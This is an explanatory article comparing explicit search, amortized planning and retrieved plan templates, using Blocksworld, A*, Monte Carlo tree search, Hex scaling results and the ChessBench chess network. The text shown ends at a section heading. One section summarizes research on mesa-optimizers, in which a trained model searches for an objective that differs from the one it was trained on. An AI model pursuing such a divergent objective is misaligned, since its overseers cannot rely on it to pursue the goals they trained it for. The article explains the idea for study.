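# Explicit search, amortized planning and retrieved plan templates in AI systems

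## What a plan is, and three ways to arrive at one

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Route finders and chess programs do some form of it, and researchers have debated in recent years whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, do it too.

An AI system can arrive at a plan in three ways. In explicit search, it uses a model of the world to generate several possible futures, evaluates them, and chooses by comparing them. In amortized planning, it passes the situation through a function trained on data from earlier searches, so most of the computation happens before the decision arises. The term comes from accounting, where it means spreading a cost over years of use, and some writers apply it to any learned mapping directly from situation to action. The system can also retrieve a stored solution,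 or an outline of one called a plan template, and fill in the details of the current case.

On a familiar problem, explicit search, amortized planning and retrieved templates can all produce the same moves. Their answers differ when the goal or the rules change, so it is useful in practice to know which one a system relies on.

### States, actions, plans and policies

A state describes everything about the situation at one moment that matters to the problem. An action turns one state into another, and a goal is a condition that only some states meet. Helmert (2026), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture course at the University of Basel, uses these ideas to formally define a state space as a set of states, a set of actions with their costs, a list of transitions (which action leads from which state to which other), an initial state and a set of goal states.

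A world model supplies the transitions by returning the state that follows from a given state and action. It can be a hand-written rulebook, a simulator or a trained neural network. Lecture slides at McGill University (2026), which follow Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (training by reward), define a model just as broadly, as anything an agent can use to predict how its environment will respond. Neither definition requires the prediction to be correct.

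A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state that meets the goal. Gupta and Nau (1992) formalize this in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*. A problem is a pair (I, G), where I is the initial state and G is the goal. P(I) is the state that results from applying the actions of a sequence P to I in order. P is a plan for the problem if P(I) is consistent with G. If any action in P is illegal in the state where it would be applied, P(I) is undefined and P is not a plan. A plan is optimal if no other plan for the same problem is shorter.

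A value estimate is a number for how good a state or action is expected to be. A policy maps a state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. It gives only one step at a time, but applying it again to each resulting state produces a sequence of actions. If that sequence ends at the goal, it is a plan, even if the policy never represented it as a whole.

Whether a system that works this way plans depends on the definition. *From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2025) reserves the word for "solvers", which work from a model, as opposed to "controllers", which select actions without a model and therefore "without a plan". The McGill University slides define planning as any computation that uses a model to create or improve a policy. By that definition, an amortized system plans only during training. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, in *Frontier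 Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, define a planner as the algorithm that finds a plan, and they score language models by whether the plan is valid, regardless of how the model produced it. Much of the dispute over language models starts from differences like these.

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and running again. Each run from input to output is called a forward pass. A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps of computation the model can do before producing a token. The chain of thought is the text the model writes before its final answer. Each pass reads what earlier passes wrote, so the model can use this text to carry intermediate results forward.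 A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. On some planning problems, Corrêa and colleagues recorded Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

### A problem in Blocksworld

Blocksworld is a toy problem with a table and some blocks. Each block sits on the table or on one other block, and at most one block can sit directly on another. The only action is to move an uncovered block onto the table or onto another uncovered block. Blocksworld has been by far the most common example in the AI planning literature since the 1960s because it is clear and simple, though Slaney and Thiébaux concede in *Blocks World* that it has "little direct practical significance".

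In an example with four blocks, B stands on C, C stands on D, and A is alone on the table. The goal is a single tower with A on B, B on C, and C on D.

Explicit search starts from the three legal moves: A onto B, B onto A, and B onto the table. The world model returns the state that follows each move, and the search compares these states with the goal. Moving A onto B meets the goal, so the search stops with that one move as its plan. If none of the moves had met the goal, the search would have continued with the moves available from each new state.

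The template "put everything on the table, then build" has slots for the names of the blocks and the order in which the goal stacks them. Filling them in requires no comparison of alternatives, and in this case gives a valid plan of five moves: B to the table, C to the table, C onto D, B onto C, A onto B. The first four moves are wasted, since they take down a tower and put it up again. Gupta and Nau show that the method never needs more than 2m moves for m blocks, since no block moves more than twice, and that writing the plan out takes time proportional to the size of the problem.

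For the amortized case, suppose engineers run a search program on many Blocksworld problems, record the first move of each plan it finds, and train a network to reproduce that move from the state and the goal. Given the four blocks above, the network outputs "A onto B", the same move that search found, but without generating alternatives or comparing possible futures. The search program made such comparisons earlier, on other problems, and they affect the network's choice only through its weights.

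Any of the three methods can produce a correct and even optimal plan, so a short plan isn't necessarily the result of search, nor a clumsy one the result of a template. Gupta and Nau also describe a slightly cleverer fixed procedure: whenever a block can go straight to its final place, move it there; otherwise, move some block that is in the wrong place to the table. On the four blocks above, this procedure also produces the single move A onto B, without comparing alternative sequences of moves.

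### When the rules change

Suppose the blocks are rearranged so that C is on A, and B and D are each alone on the table. The only goal is to get A onto B, so it doesn't matter where C and D end up. Under the ordinary rules, the template moves C to the table and then A onto B, and no plan is shorter.

If a new rule limits the table to three stacks, the move "C to the table" becomes illegal. A with C on top is one stack, and B and D are the other two, so the table is already full.

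For explicit search, the change goes into the world model, which no longer includes that move. Six legal first moves remain, and none of them reaches the goal. Searching one step further finds the only two-move plan left, which is C onto D, then A onto B. The search needs the updated model, but no new training or stored experience of crowded tables. Under the old rules, "C to the table" and "C onto D" would be equally good first moves, and the search might well return the illegal one.

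The template fails at its first instruction. The cleverer procedure fails too, because it also puts C on the table, since C is not part of the goal and is in the way of A. Gupta and Nau write that a table of limited size "requires different planning algorithms", and they give one for a table with room for three or more stacks. It piles all the blocks into two temporary towers, then moves blocks back and forth between them to expose each block when its turn comes. For four blocks, their bound is fewer than 28 moves. A system that stored this method as a second template and knew when to switch would cope, but the knowledge of the new method has to come from somewhere other than the old template.

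The trained policy's result depends on details of its training. Under the old rules, moving C to the table and moving C onto D each begin a two-move plan. If the search program that supplied the training answers broke such ties in favour of the table, the network will output a move that is now illegal; if it broke them the other way, the network will output the right move by luck. If the network's input does not include the size of the table, changing that size cannot affect the output. A policy trained on tables of many sizes, with the limit among its inputs, would have better prospects, but its success would still depend on how well it generalizes to limits and arrangements not seen in training.

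### The cost of looking at everything

Search adapts well, but the usual reason to build a different kind of system is the number of states. Four blocks allow 73 arrangements. *Number of "sets of lists"* in the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, breaks this figure down by stack size: 24 arrangements have a single tower of four, 24 have a tower of three and a lone block, 12 have two pairs, 12 have one pair and two lone blocks, and one has every block on the table. The limit of three stacks therefore rules out only the arrangement with every block on the table, which the template always passes through.

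Helmert gives 58,941,091 arrangements for ten blocks and about 1.29 quadrillion for sixteen. A program that examined a million arrangements a second would take about a minute to examine all of them for ten blocks and about 41 years for sixteen.

These figures count against exhaustive search, which visits every state, but much less against search in general, because a program can search only a tiny, well-chosen part of the space. Slaney and Thiébaux report that their program for finding optimal plans works "pretty well" with up to about 150 blocks. Corrêa and colleagues gave three classical planners (programs that search for a plan in a formally specified problem) 45 Blocksworld tasks with as many as 477 blocks, and the best planner solved 29 of them within half an hour each.

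The amount of computation needed also depends on whether the plan must be the shortest. Finding any valid plan in Blocksworld takes little computation, as the template shows, but Gupta and Nau prove that finding the shortest one is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. They trace the difficulty to what they call deadlocks. Suppose A stands on C and B on D, and the goal is A on D and B on C. Each block is in the other's way, so one of them must first be moved to the table. Either will do here, but when many deadlocks overlap, the choice of block can affect the length of the plan. In one of their examples, moving block j to the table would break three deadlocks at once, and moving any other candidate would break only two. Yet every plan that puts j on the table takes at least 16 moves, and the shortest plan takes 15. A rule that always chooses the block that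 breaks the most deadlocks would miss the shortest plan. Comparing the plans that follow from each choice would find it, but the computation required can grow very fast with the number of blocks.

*Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) describes the same trade-off in more general terms. Learners and solvers both compute a function from inputs to outputs. A learner derives the function from data beforehand and then answers fast. A solver needs no training and computes each answer from a model when the input arrives, so it can handle any problem that fits the model, but the computation may be long. Geffner adds that a network with fixed-size inputs is suitable for chess, where the board size is constant, but not for Blocksworld problems of arbitrary size. Language models accept texts of varying length, which eases this difficulty, but what they learned on five blocks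 may not hold for fifty.

### The three compared

| | Stored beforehand | Computed at the decision | If the goal changes | If the rules change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit search | A world model and a test or value estimate for states | Several possible futures and a comparison between them | Search again with the new goal; value estimates made for the old goal may mislead | Works once the world model is up to date |
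| Amortized planning | A function trained on the results of search | One output of that function for the present state | Works if the goal is an input and training covered similar goals | May fail until retrained, unless training covered such changes |
| Plan template | Solutions or outlines with slots | A choice of template and the contents of its slots | Works if the new goal fits the slots | Fails if a stored step becomes illegal or stops having its effect |

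The rows describe ideal types, and real systems mix them. The strongest chess and Go programs have long used a trained network to suggest moves and estimate values, and a search to compare the suggested moves. Language models are harder to classify, and the claim that they only retrieve plans is one of several positions. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's chain of thought on Blocksworld problems and found that it often moved every block to the table and then built the goal from scratch, which is the template used in the five-move plan above. The model may have learned this method from its training text or worked it out itself, and the chain of thought is consistent with both explanations. In either case, a learned function generated the text, one forward pass at a time.

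## Explicit search over a world model

A system performs explicit search if, when making a decision, it uses a world model, generates more than one possible future, evaluates those futures against a goal, and chooses based on how the evaluations compare. A system that fails one of these conditions can still choose well, but it loses a particular ability that depends on that condition.

Without a world model, a system can only compare actions by numbers it has learned for them. For example, a policy might give moving block A onto block B a probability of 0.8 and moving B onto A a probability of 0.1. The policy doesn't represent the arrangement of blocks that either action would produce, so it can't work out what a new rule would change.

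To choose a plan, a system must generate more than one possible future and evaluate them. A navigation program that simulates only its one stored route may detect that a bridge is closed, but it has no alternative route. If it generates several routes without evaluating them, it can predict what would happen on each but has no basis for choosing one.

The last condition is that the choice depends on the comparison. A chess program fails this condition if it searches and evaluates thousands of positions but then plays the move in its opening book regardless of the results. Testing for this dependence in a trained neural network requires a causal test, because the network may represent several futures and still choose by other means. Researchers can change the network's internal evaluation of one future and see whether its choice changes.

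### A*

A* finds the lowest-cost path from a start to a goal. *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) introduced it with the example of finding the shortest road route between two cities. Its world model is a "successor operator", which takes a state and returns the states one step away, with the cost of each step. The algorithm uses this operator to generate the parts of the map it needs, so the whole map doesn't have to be drawn beforehand.

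For every state n that it reaches, A* computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the cost still to come. Their sum estimates the total cost of a path through n. On a road map, h can be the straight-line distance to the goal, since no road is shorter than that. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Put the start on a list of open states.
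2. Take the open state with the lowest f.
3. If it is a goal, stop and trace the path back to the start.
4. Otherwise, close it, generate its successors, compute their f values and add them to the list. If this uncovers a cheaper path to a state reached earlier, lower that state's g and, if it was closed, open it again. Return to step 2.

Hart and colleagues illustrate the bookkeeping with a small graph. From the start s, the step to n1 costs 3 and the step to n2 costs 7. From n1, the step to n2 costs 3 and the step to n3 costs 2. We can complete the problem by adding a goal that costs 2 to reach from n2 and 6 from n3, and setting h to 4 at n1, 2 at n2 and 5 at n3.

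Expanding s gives f = 3 + 4 = 7 for n1 and f = 7 + 2 = 9 for n2, so A* expands n1 next. The path through n1 reaches n2 at a cost of 6 instead of 7, which lowers n2's f to 8, while n3 has f = 5 + 5 = 10. A* therefore expands n2 and reaches the goal at a total cost of 8. The goal now has the lowest f on the list, so A* stops without expanding n3.

In this example h never exceeds the true remaining cost. Hart and colleagues prove that A* always returns a least-cost path under that condition, provided that a path exists and that no step costs less than some fixed positive amount. The main step of the proof is by contradiction. Suppose A* were about to stop at a goal by a path that costs more than the least-cost path. Some state on the least-cost path would still be open, and because h does not overestimate, its f would be no higher than the cost of that path, so A* would have taken that state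 first.

A* is no longer guaranteed to find the lowest-cost path if h overestimates the remaining cost. If h at n2 were 6 instead of 2, the f values after A* expands n1 would be 12 for n2 and 10 for n3. A* would then go through n3, reach the goal at a cost of 11, and stop without expanding n2, because 11 is less than 12. Setting h to zero everywhere always preserves the guarantee, but A* then expands nodes in order of path cost alone, with nothing to guide it toward the goal.

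### Monte Carlo tree search

A game adds an opponent, and chess and Go have far too many continuations to follow to the end. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of positions that goes deeper where the moves look good, and it scores unfinished lines with an estimate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that uses this search to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaZero's world model is the exact rules of the game, which its programmers supplied. A neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a value estimate from -1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

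The search stores three numbers for each move a in each position s of the tree: P(s,a), the probability the network assigns to the move; N(s,a), the number of times the search has tried it; and Q(s,a), the average value of the positions the search has reached through it. The search runs many simulations, each with four phases.

In selection, the simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score until it arrives at a position that is new to the tree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the full rule for the score:

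Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √ΣN / (1 + N(s,a))

Here ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves from s, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network favours and the search has seldom tried. In expansion, the program adds the new position to the tree. In evaluation, it runs the network once on that position to get a value estimate and move probabilities. In backup, it retraces the path, adds one to each N and updates each Q to the new average.

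The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older versions of the search, which evaluated a position by playing quick games from it to the end. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues dropped these playouts in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, and relied on the network's estimate alone (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*).

For example, if c = 1 and a position has three moves, the bonus for move A after 16 simulations is 0.6 × √16 / 11, or about 0.22.

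| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | -0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The next simulation follows B, although the network initially favoured A. Suppose the simulation finds a strong reply for the opponent, and the network values the resulting position at -0.90 for the player choosing now. Backup changes Q for B from 0.30 to (5 × 0.30 - 0.90) / 6 = 0.10 and raises B's visit count to 6. B's score falls to 0.28 while A's stays at about 0.32, so the simulation after that follows A.

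After the last simulation (AlphaZero ran 800 per move in training), the program chooses a move using only the visit counts of the moves available in the current position. In matches it plays the move with the most visits. Visit counts are more reliable than Q because a single overestimate can give a rarely tried move a high Q, while a move gets hundreds of visits only if its score stays high as simulations continue.

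Averaging differs from the method used in older chess programs, which assume the best reply at every level and carry a single extreme value back to the top. Silver, Hubert and colleagues argue that the older method also carries up a neural network's largest errors, while errors tend to cancel out in an average. Their program examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for its opponent Stockfish, so most of the pruning came from the network's guesses.

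MuZero, DeepMind's later program, replaces the constant c with a factor that rises slowly with the number of visits, according to *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020).

### What the guarantees cost

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists, and optimal if no valid plan scores better on the planning objective than the one it returns. A* has all three properties under the conditions that Hart and colleagues state, as long as the successor operator is accurate. Monte Carlo tree search converges to the best play only as the number of simulations grows without limit, as *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) notes in its description of MuZero. After 800 simulations, it may still have missed a reply that refutes the move it ranks highest.

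Finding a plan whenever one exists is computationally hard in general. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, analysed problems in which a state is a list of conditions, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and postconditions, which hold after it. Bylander proved that deciding whether such a problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. Computer scientists assume that no fast method solves every case of a PSPACE-complete problem, though nobody has proved this.

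Bylander's procedure needs little memory but can take a very long time. With 20 conditions there are 2^20 states, a little over a million, and a plan may have to pass through a large share of them. To find out whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, the procedure tries every state as a midpoint and checks whether each half can be done in N/2 steps, splitting the halves in the same way. For a million steps, the splitting goes only about 20 levels deep, and the program has to store only the states it is trying at each level, a few dozen in all. But it may have to try a million midpoints at each level, and the number of checks multiplies from one level to the next.

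The result holds even if every action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. But if actions can make conditions true and never false, the problem is only NP-complete, because no plan needs more steps than there are conditions.

Finding a shortest plan can be harder than finding any plan. When each action requires one true condition and makes one other condition true, a program can quickly decide whether a plan exists, but deciding whether one exists within a given number of steps is NP-complete. The hard part is choosing a small set of intermediate conditions that serve several goals at once.

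Bylander points out that these worst-case results hold however the planner works, including for reactive planners and for case-based planners, which start from stored cases. The difficulty therefore comes from guaranteeing a solution to every solvable problem, rather than from search itself. If the usual assumption is right, a trained network or a library of templates that always answers quickly must fail on some problems. Many useful problems are much easier than the worst case, however. Bylander includes a slightly modified Blocksworld among them, and he considers methods that solve most cases a valid approach.

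### Buying search with training

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much training can replace search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Jones then had the snapshots play one another and used the results to calculate their Elo ratings. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their odds of winning. Jones used MoHex, a program that plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9, to set the zero of the scale.

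All the models trained with a search tree of 64 nodes. Jones then had snapshots of the 9×9 models play with trees of 1 to 512 nodes. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reuses the data, points out that any difference in strength between tree sizes for the same snapshot therefore comes from the search at play time. Larger trees made the snapshots substantially stronger, up to a plateau.

Jones found that with ten times more training compute, a system needs only about one-fifteenth of the compute at play time to reach the same strength. The reduction stops when the search tree has a single node, because no search remains.

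An agent uses training compute once, before play, and search compute on every move. If one agent takes 1,000 units of compute to train and 15 per move, and an equally strong agent takes 10,000 to train and 1 per move, the second saves 14 units per move and has used less compute in total after about 640 moves. A program that plays millions of games should therefore rely more on training, and one built for a single match should rely more on search.

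Jones had expected search during play to need much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could be exchanged for the other so easily. He decided the key difference was that a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. He measured the exchange rate in only one game, which has simple rules, using small networks and an unusual version of the search. His best value for c was about 1/16, against 2 in earlier work, so his searches gave less weight to the network's first guesses. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found playing strength growing with compute in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago, which supports the smooth growth in Jones's data but doesn't test the exchange rate.

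### Search and optimizers

Writers on AI safety often discuss search under the name of optimization. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of candidates, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The paper coined the term mesa-optimizer for a trained model that is itself an optimizer, and warns that such a model's objective may differ from the one used to train it. If all the doors in the training mazes are red, a network rewarded for reaching doors may learn to search for red things instead of doors.

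This definition overlaps with the four conditions for explicit search, but each covers cases the other excludes. Both require several candidates, an evaluation of them and a choice based on that evaluation. Hubinger and colleagues do not require a world model, so they count ordinary neural network training as an optimizer, although training compares settings of the weights and does not predict a sequence of actions. But they do require the objective to be inside the system, while explicit search allows a judge outside the system to score the futures.

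Both definitions concern what happens inside a system, so you can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it meets them. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well, but only because a person searched for a shape that would.

They also explain when training should favour a model that searches. Let P be the total optimization effort available in training, N the number of different situations the model will face, x the effort the model can apply by itself at the time of the decision, and f(x) the training effort needed to give it that ability. The effort that goes into each situation is then

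(P - f(x)) / N + x

Suppose each unit of x takes 10 units of training effort. With 5 situations, adding a unit of x removes 2 units of training from each situation and gives back 1, so ready-made responses are better. With 100 situations, it removes 0.1 and gives back 1, so search is much better.

The formula, which Hubinger and colleagues call a toy model, assumes that every situation needs an entirely different response. Jones's results suggest that its conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. A 9×9 Hex board allows far more positions than training could cover one by one, yet training replaced search at a good rate, presumably because what a network learns in one position carries over to others.

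Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general, precise definition, which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso (2023) proposed looking inside the network for candidate plans and their evaluations, which are more concrete.

### Hard cases

A search with a wrong world model is still a search, since it generates futures and compares them. A Blocksworld program that still uses the old table rules is sound with respect to its model but no longer with respect to the real table. MuZero is a milder case. It learns a model that predicts rewards, values and likely moves but isn't trained to reproduce the board. It satisfies all four conditions, and its choices are only as good as those predictions. A model cannot be arbitrarily bad, though, because if it returned the same next state for every action, all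 the futures would tie and comparing them could not affect the choice.

Sampling many answers and keeping the one a checker prefers is harder to classify. If a language model has a 5 percent chance of writing a valid plan on each independent attempt, twenty attempts have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one (1 - 0.95^20). Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers the model and the checker together as one system, but not the model alone.

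Under the four conditions, whether sampling plans and checking them counts as explicit search depends on how the checker works. If the checker runs each plan step by step through the rules of Blocksworld, it uses a world model, and the combination is a crude form of explicit search. Unlike A*, it doesn't use the results of one attempt to direct the next. If the checker is instead a trained network that scores the text of a plan without working out what each step does, the combination is not explicit search, because it doesn't compare the states the plans would lead to. Neither version is complete, because more samples don't help if the model generating the plans has no chance of producing a valid one.

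A thermostat comes closer to meeting the definitions than a bottle cap does, because it has a goal and makes a comparison. It compares the room's present temperature with a set target and turns the heating on when the room is colder. But it does not predict what the room would be like with the heating on and with it off, and it has no set of candidates to choose from, so it fails both definitions. A heating controller that simulated the next day under several schedules and picked the cheapest one that kept the house warm would satisfy both.

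The most awkward case is a search that learned guesses have pruned to a single line. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.99 and move B 0.01, and untried moves start with Q = 0. After 99 simulations, all through A, suppose Q for A is 0.20. With c = 1, A's score is about 0.30 and B's is about 0.10, so B remains untried. If the network is equally confident at every later move, the program has followed one line of play without comparing alternatives.

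On that decision the program fails the condition of generating more than one future. But if the line through A had turned out badly and Q for A had dropped below zero, B's score would have overtaken A's and the search would have tried B. The program's choice therefore depended on its evaluation of the line, unlike the choice of a network that simply plays its most probable move. Both would play the same move here, so an observer could tell them apart only by making the line through A look bad and checking whether the program switches to B.

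## Amortized planning: learning from the answers that search gives

To build an amortized planner, engineers need a large set of problems that a search has already solved, and a function that gives good answers to problems outside that set. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from chess, where search programs can label billions of positions.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Some writers on AI safety distinguish the two ways of planning by what each one optimizes, using terms from Bayesian statistics. Let x be a problem, such as a chess position, let a be a possible answer, and let L(a, x) measure how bad that answer is. Direct optimization begins when the problem arrives and looks for the answer with the lowest L:

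a* = argmin_a L(a, x)

Amortized optimization happens earlier, on a data set D of problems with known good answers. It adjusts the weights φ of a function f until the function's outputs come as close as possible to those answers:

φ* = argmin_φ E_D [ ℓ(a*, f_φ(x)) ]

Here E_D is the average over the data set, and ℓ measures how far an output is from the recorded answer. When a new problem arrives, the system computes f(x) once and returns the result. It doesn't try other answers or use L.

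A direct optimizer can keep improving its answer to x if it has more time, while f returns the same answer however long the user waits. More training on the same data only brings f closer to the recorded answers, including the wrong ones. Extra computing power helps more if it is used to solve new problems and add the solved problems to D.

Like Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, direct optimization doesn't require a world model, so it is a wider category than explicit search.

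"Amortized" can mean any learned mapping from situation to action or, more narrowly, one learned from answers that search produced. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, a network that predicts which move a human player of a given rating will choose and gets 57.1 percent of moves right on a standard test set. Maia-3 is amortized in the broad sense but fits the narrow one only loosely, since human players calculate some lines ahead but also play from habit and blunder, and Maia-3 learns to reproduce all of it. A network trained on a strong search program's answers learns judgements that are more useful for planning because they already take distant consequences into account.

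Some researchers object that direct and amortized optimization are the ends of a spectrum. An engineer can sample twenty plans from a language model at every decision and keep the one a checker rates best, train the model on the selected plans so that a single sample is usually good enough, or do some of each. Jones's Hex players show the same gradation. They ran with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes, and no tree size marks the point where amortized play turns into search.

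The objection also applies to the network's internal computation. If a small search is the best way to match the recorded answers, a network with enough layers might learn to perform one within a forward pass. Researchers have reported signs of look-ahead inside one chess network. "Amortized" therefore describes how a network was trained and how the surrounding program uses it, without specifying what computation the network learned.

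### The loss and the loop

The simplest way to learn from a search is to copy its chosen move. If the search picked move a* in state s, and the network gives that move the probability P(a*|s), the loss for this example is

-log P(a*|s)

A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all examples.

AlphaZero and its relatives copy more than the chosen move. The share of the search's visits that each move received, π(a|s), becomes the target for the network's probabilities p(a|s):

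-Σ_a π(a|s) log p(a|s)

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a search of 800 simulations visits them 200, 580 and 20 times. The targets are 0.25, 0.725 and 0.025, and the loss is about 1.06. Matching the targets exactly would lower the loss to 0.67, its minimum for this position. Training therefore moves probability from A and C to B. The same network also learns to predict the result of the game from each position, and these predictions are the value estimates.

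In the next round of games, the search starts from the new probabilities. It tries B early and uses fewer simulations on A, which leaves more for the replies to B. It may then find an even better move, which becomes the next target. Repeating this process improves the policy as long as the search finds better moves than the network's first guesses.

Monroe and colleagues write that playing the games takes by far the most computation in this process, because each position typically requires hundreds of network evaluations. They skipped this step by training on stored games from an April 2024 run of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. A network can thus learn from search without taking part in the loop, if someone has already run the searches.

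### ChessBench

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a search program's skill they could train into a network that plays without searching. The training data came from Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine. They extracted about 530 million distinct positions from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess, and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. The resulting data set, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion move values, which a single copy of Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to produce.

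Stockfish gives its evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted a score of c centipawns into a winning chance with a standard formula:

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(-0.00368 · c))

An advantage of one pawn gives a winning chance of 59 percent. They divided the range from 0 to 100 percent into 128 equal bins and trained transformers, the type of network that language models use, to predict the right bin. The input is a text description of the position s together with one legal move a. The loss is

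-Σ_z q(z) log P(z|s,a)

where z runs over the bins, and q puts most of its weight on the bin with Stockfish's value and a little on the bins next to it. To choose a move, the program runs the network on every legal move, computes the expected winning chance for each, and plays the highest.

The largest network had 270 million parameters in 16 layers. Ruoss and colleagues entered it in a tournament against other engines and gave each engine 10,000 chess puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move of the solution was right.

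| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench network, 9M parameters | None | 2025 | 88.9% |
| ChessBench network, 136M | None | 2259 | 94.5% |
| ChessBench network, 270M | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value of each move | One move deep | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, full | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
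| Leela, policy only | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value of each move | One move deep | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, full | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, the teacher | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

The student finished 412 Elo points below its teacher. At that gap, the weaker player can expect to score about 9 percent in a match. Ruoss and colleagues warn that differences in training and input make many comparisons between engines uncertain, but the Leela rows compare the same network with and without search. With 400 simulations, the network gains 566 points over its policy alone, even though the policy was trained on the results of such searches, so the network evidently misses a great deal of what search finds.

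The gap looks much smaller on puzzles. The largest ChessBench network solved almost as many as the full AlphaZero, yet it was 171 points weaker in the tournament. A puzzle lasts only a few moves, so it gives a player far fewer chances to go wrong than a game, which has dozens. Strong human players who reviewed the network's games found that a single tactical blunder decided the game in most of its losses to other programs.

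Bigger networks did better, and so did deeper ones up to a point. In tests with small networks of equal size, the 2-layer network solved 55 percent of the puzzles, the 4-layer network solved 41 percent, and those with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved about 80 percent. Giving Stockfish ten times longer per move to label the training data made no clear difference, which suggests that performance was limited by the student network's small size rather than by the quality of the answers.

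The choice of training target mattered more. Small networks trained on Stockfish's value for every move solved 83 percent of the puzzles, while networks trained on the same games but only on its best move solved 66 percent. The best move alone gives the student no information about how close the alternatives came, or which of them would lose at once.

The network also had trouble finishing won games, because a policy can choose good moves one at a time without keeping to a plan. When several moves lead to mate, all of them fall into the top bin, and the network has no record of which mate it was playing toward on the previous turn. In one position it chose a mate in five over a mate in three, and nothing made it continue with that line on the next move. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this in play with an outside check. If the network put its top five moves above 99 percent and Stockfish's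 evaluation agreed, the program played Stockfish's choice among them.

### Why 2895 and 2299 are both right

The same network reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2895 against human opponents on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Taken at face value, that rating would put the student well above its teacher, which was rated 2711.

But a rating depends on the pool of opponents. People on Lichess rarely play against programs, so the human and program rating scales can drift apart. The network was rated 2299 against other programs on the site, and Ruoss and colleagues used that number to set the scale of their tournament ratings. They also suggest that people resign lost positions, so the network doesn't have to finish them, and that programs punish its tactical errors more severely.

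In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid calling such networks "grandmaster". They point out that the results against humans come from online blitz and that nobody has tested the networks at classical time controls. The 2299 rating is the one to compare with the teacher's 2711.

### What the overlap rules out

Memorizing the half a billion training positions would not explain the network's score of 95.4 percent on the puzzles. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions occur in the training data, and that figure does not count solutions. A network that had memorized those puzzles and could solve no others would score 1.33 percent. The overlap is larger for the ordinary test set, at 14.7 percent, mostly because games often share opening positions.

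This rules out looking up whole positions, but not recognizing familiar parts of them, such as a king trapped behind its own pawns, which appear in many positions that otherwise differ. Chess players also rely on such patterns, so using them is not a defect, but they may stop working when the rest of the position changes. Testing for that requires positions that are unlike the training data, not just absent from it.

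### Is it a search one move deep?

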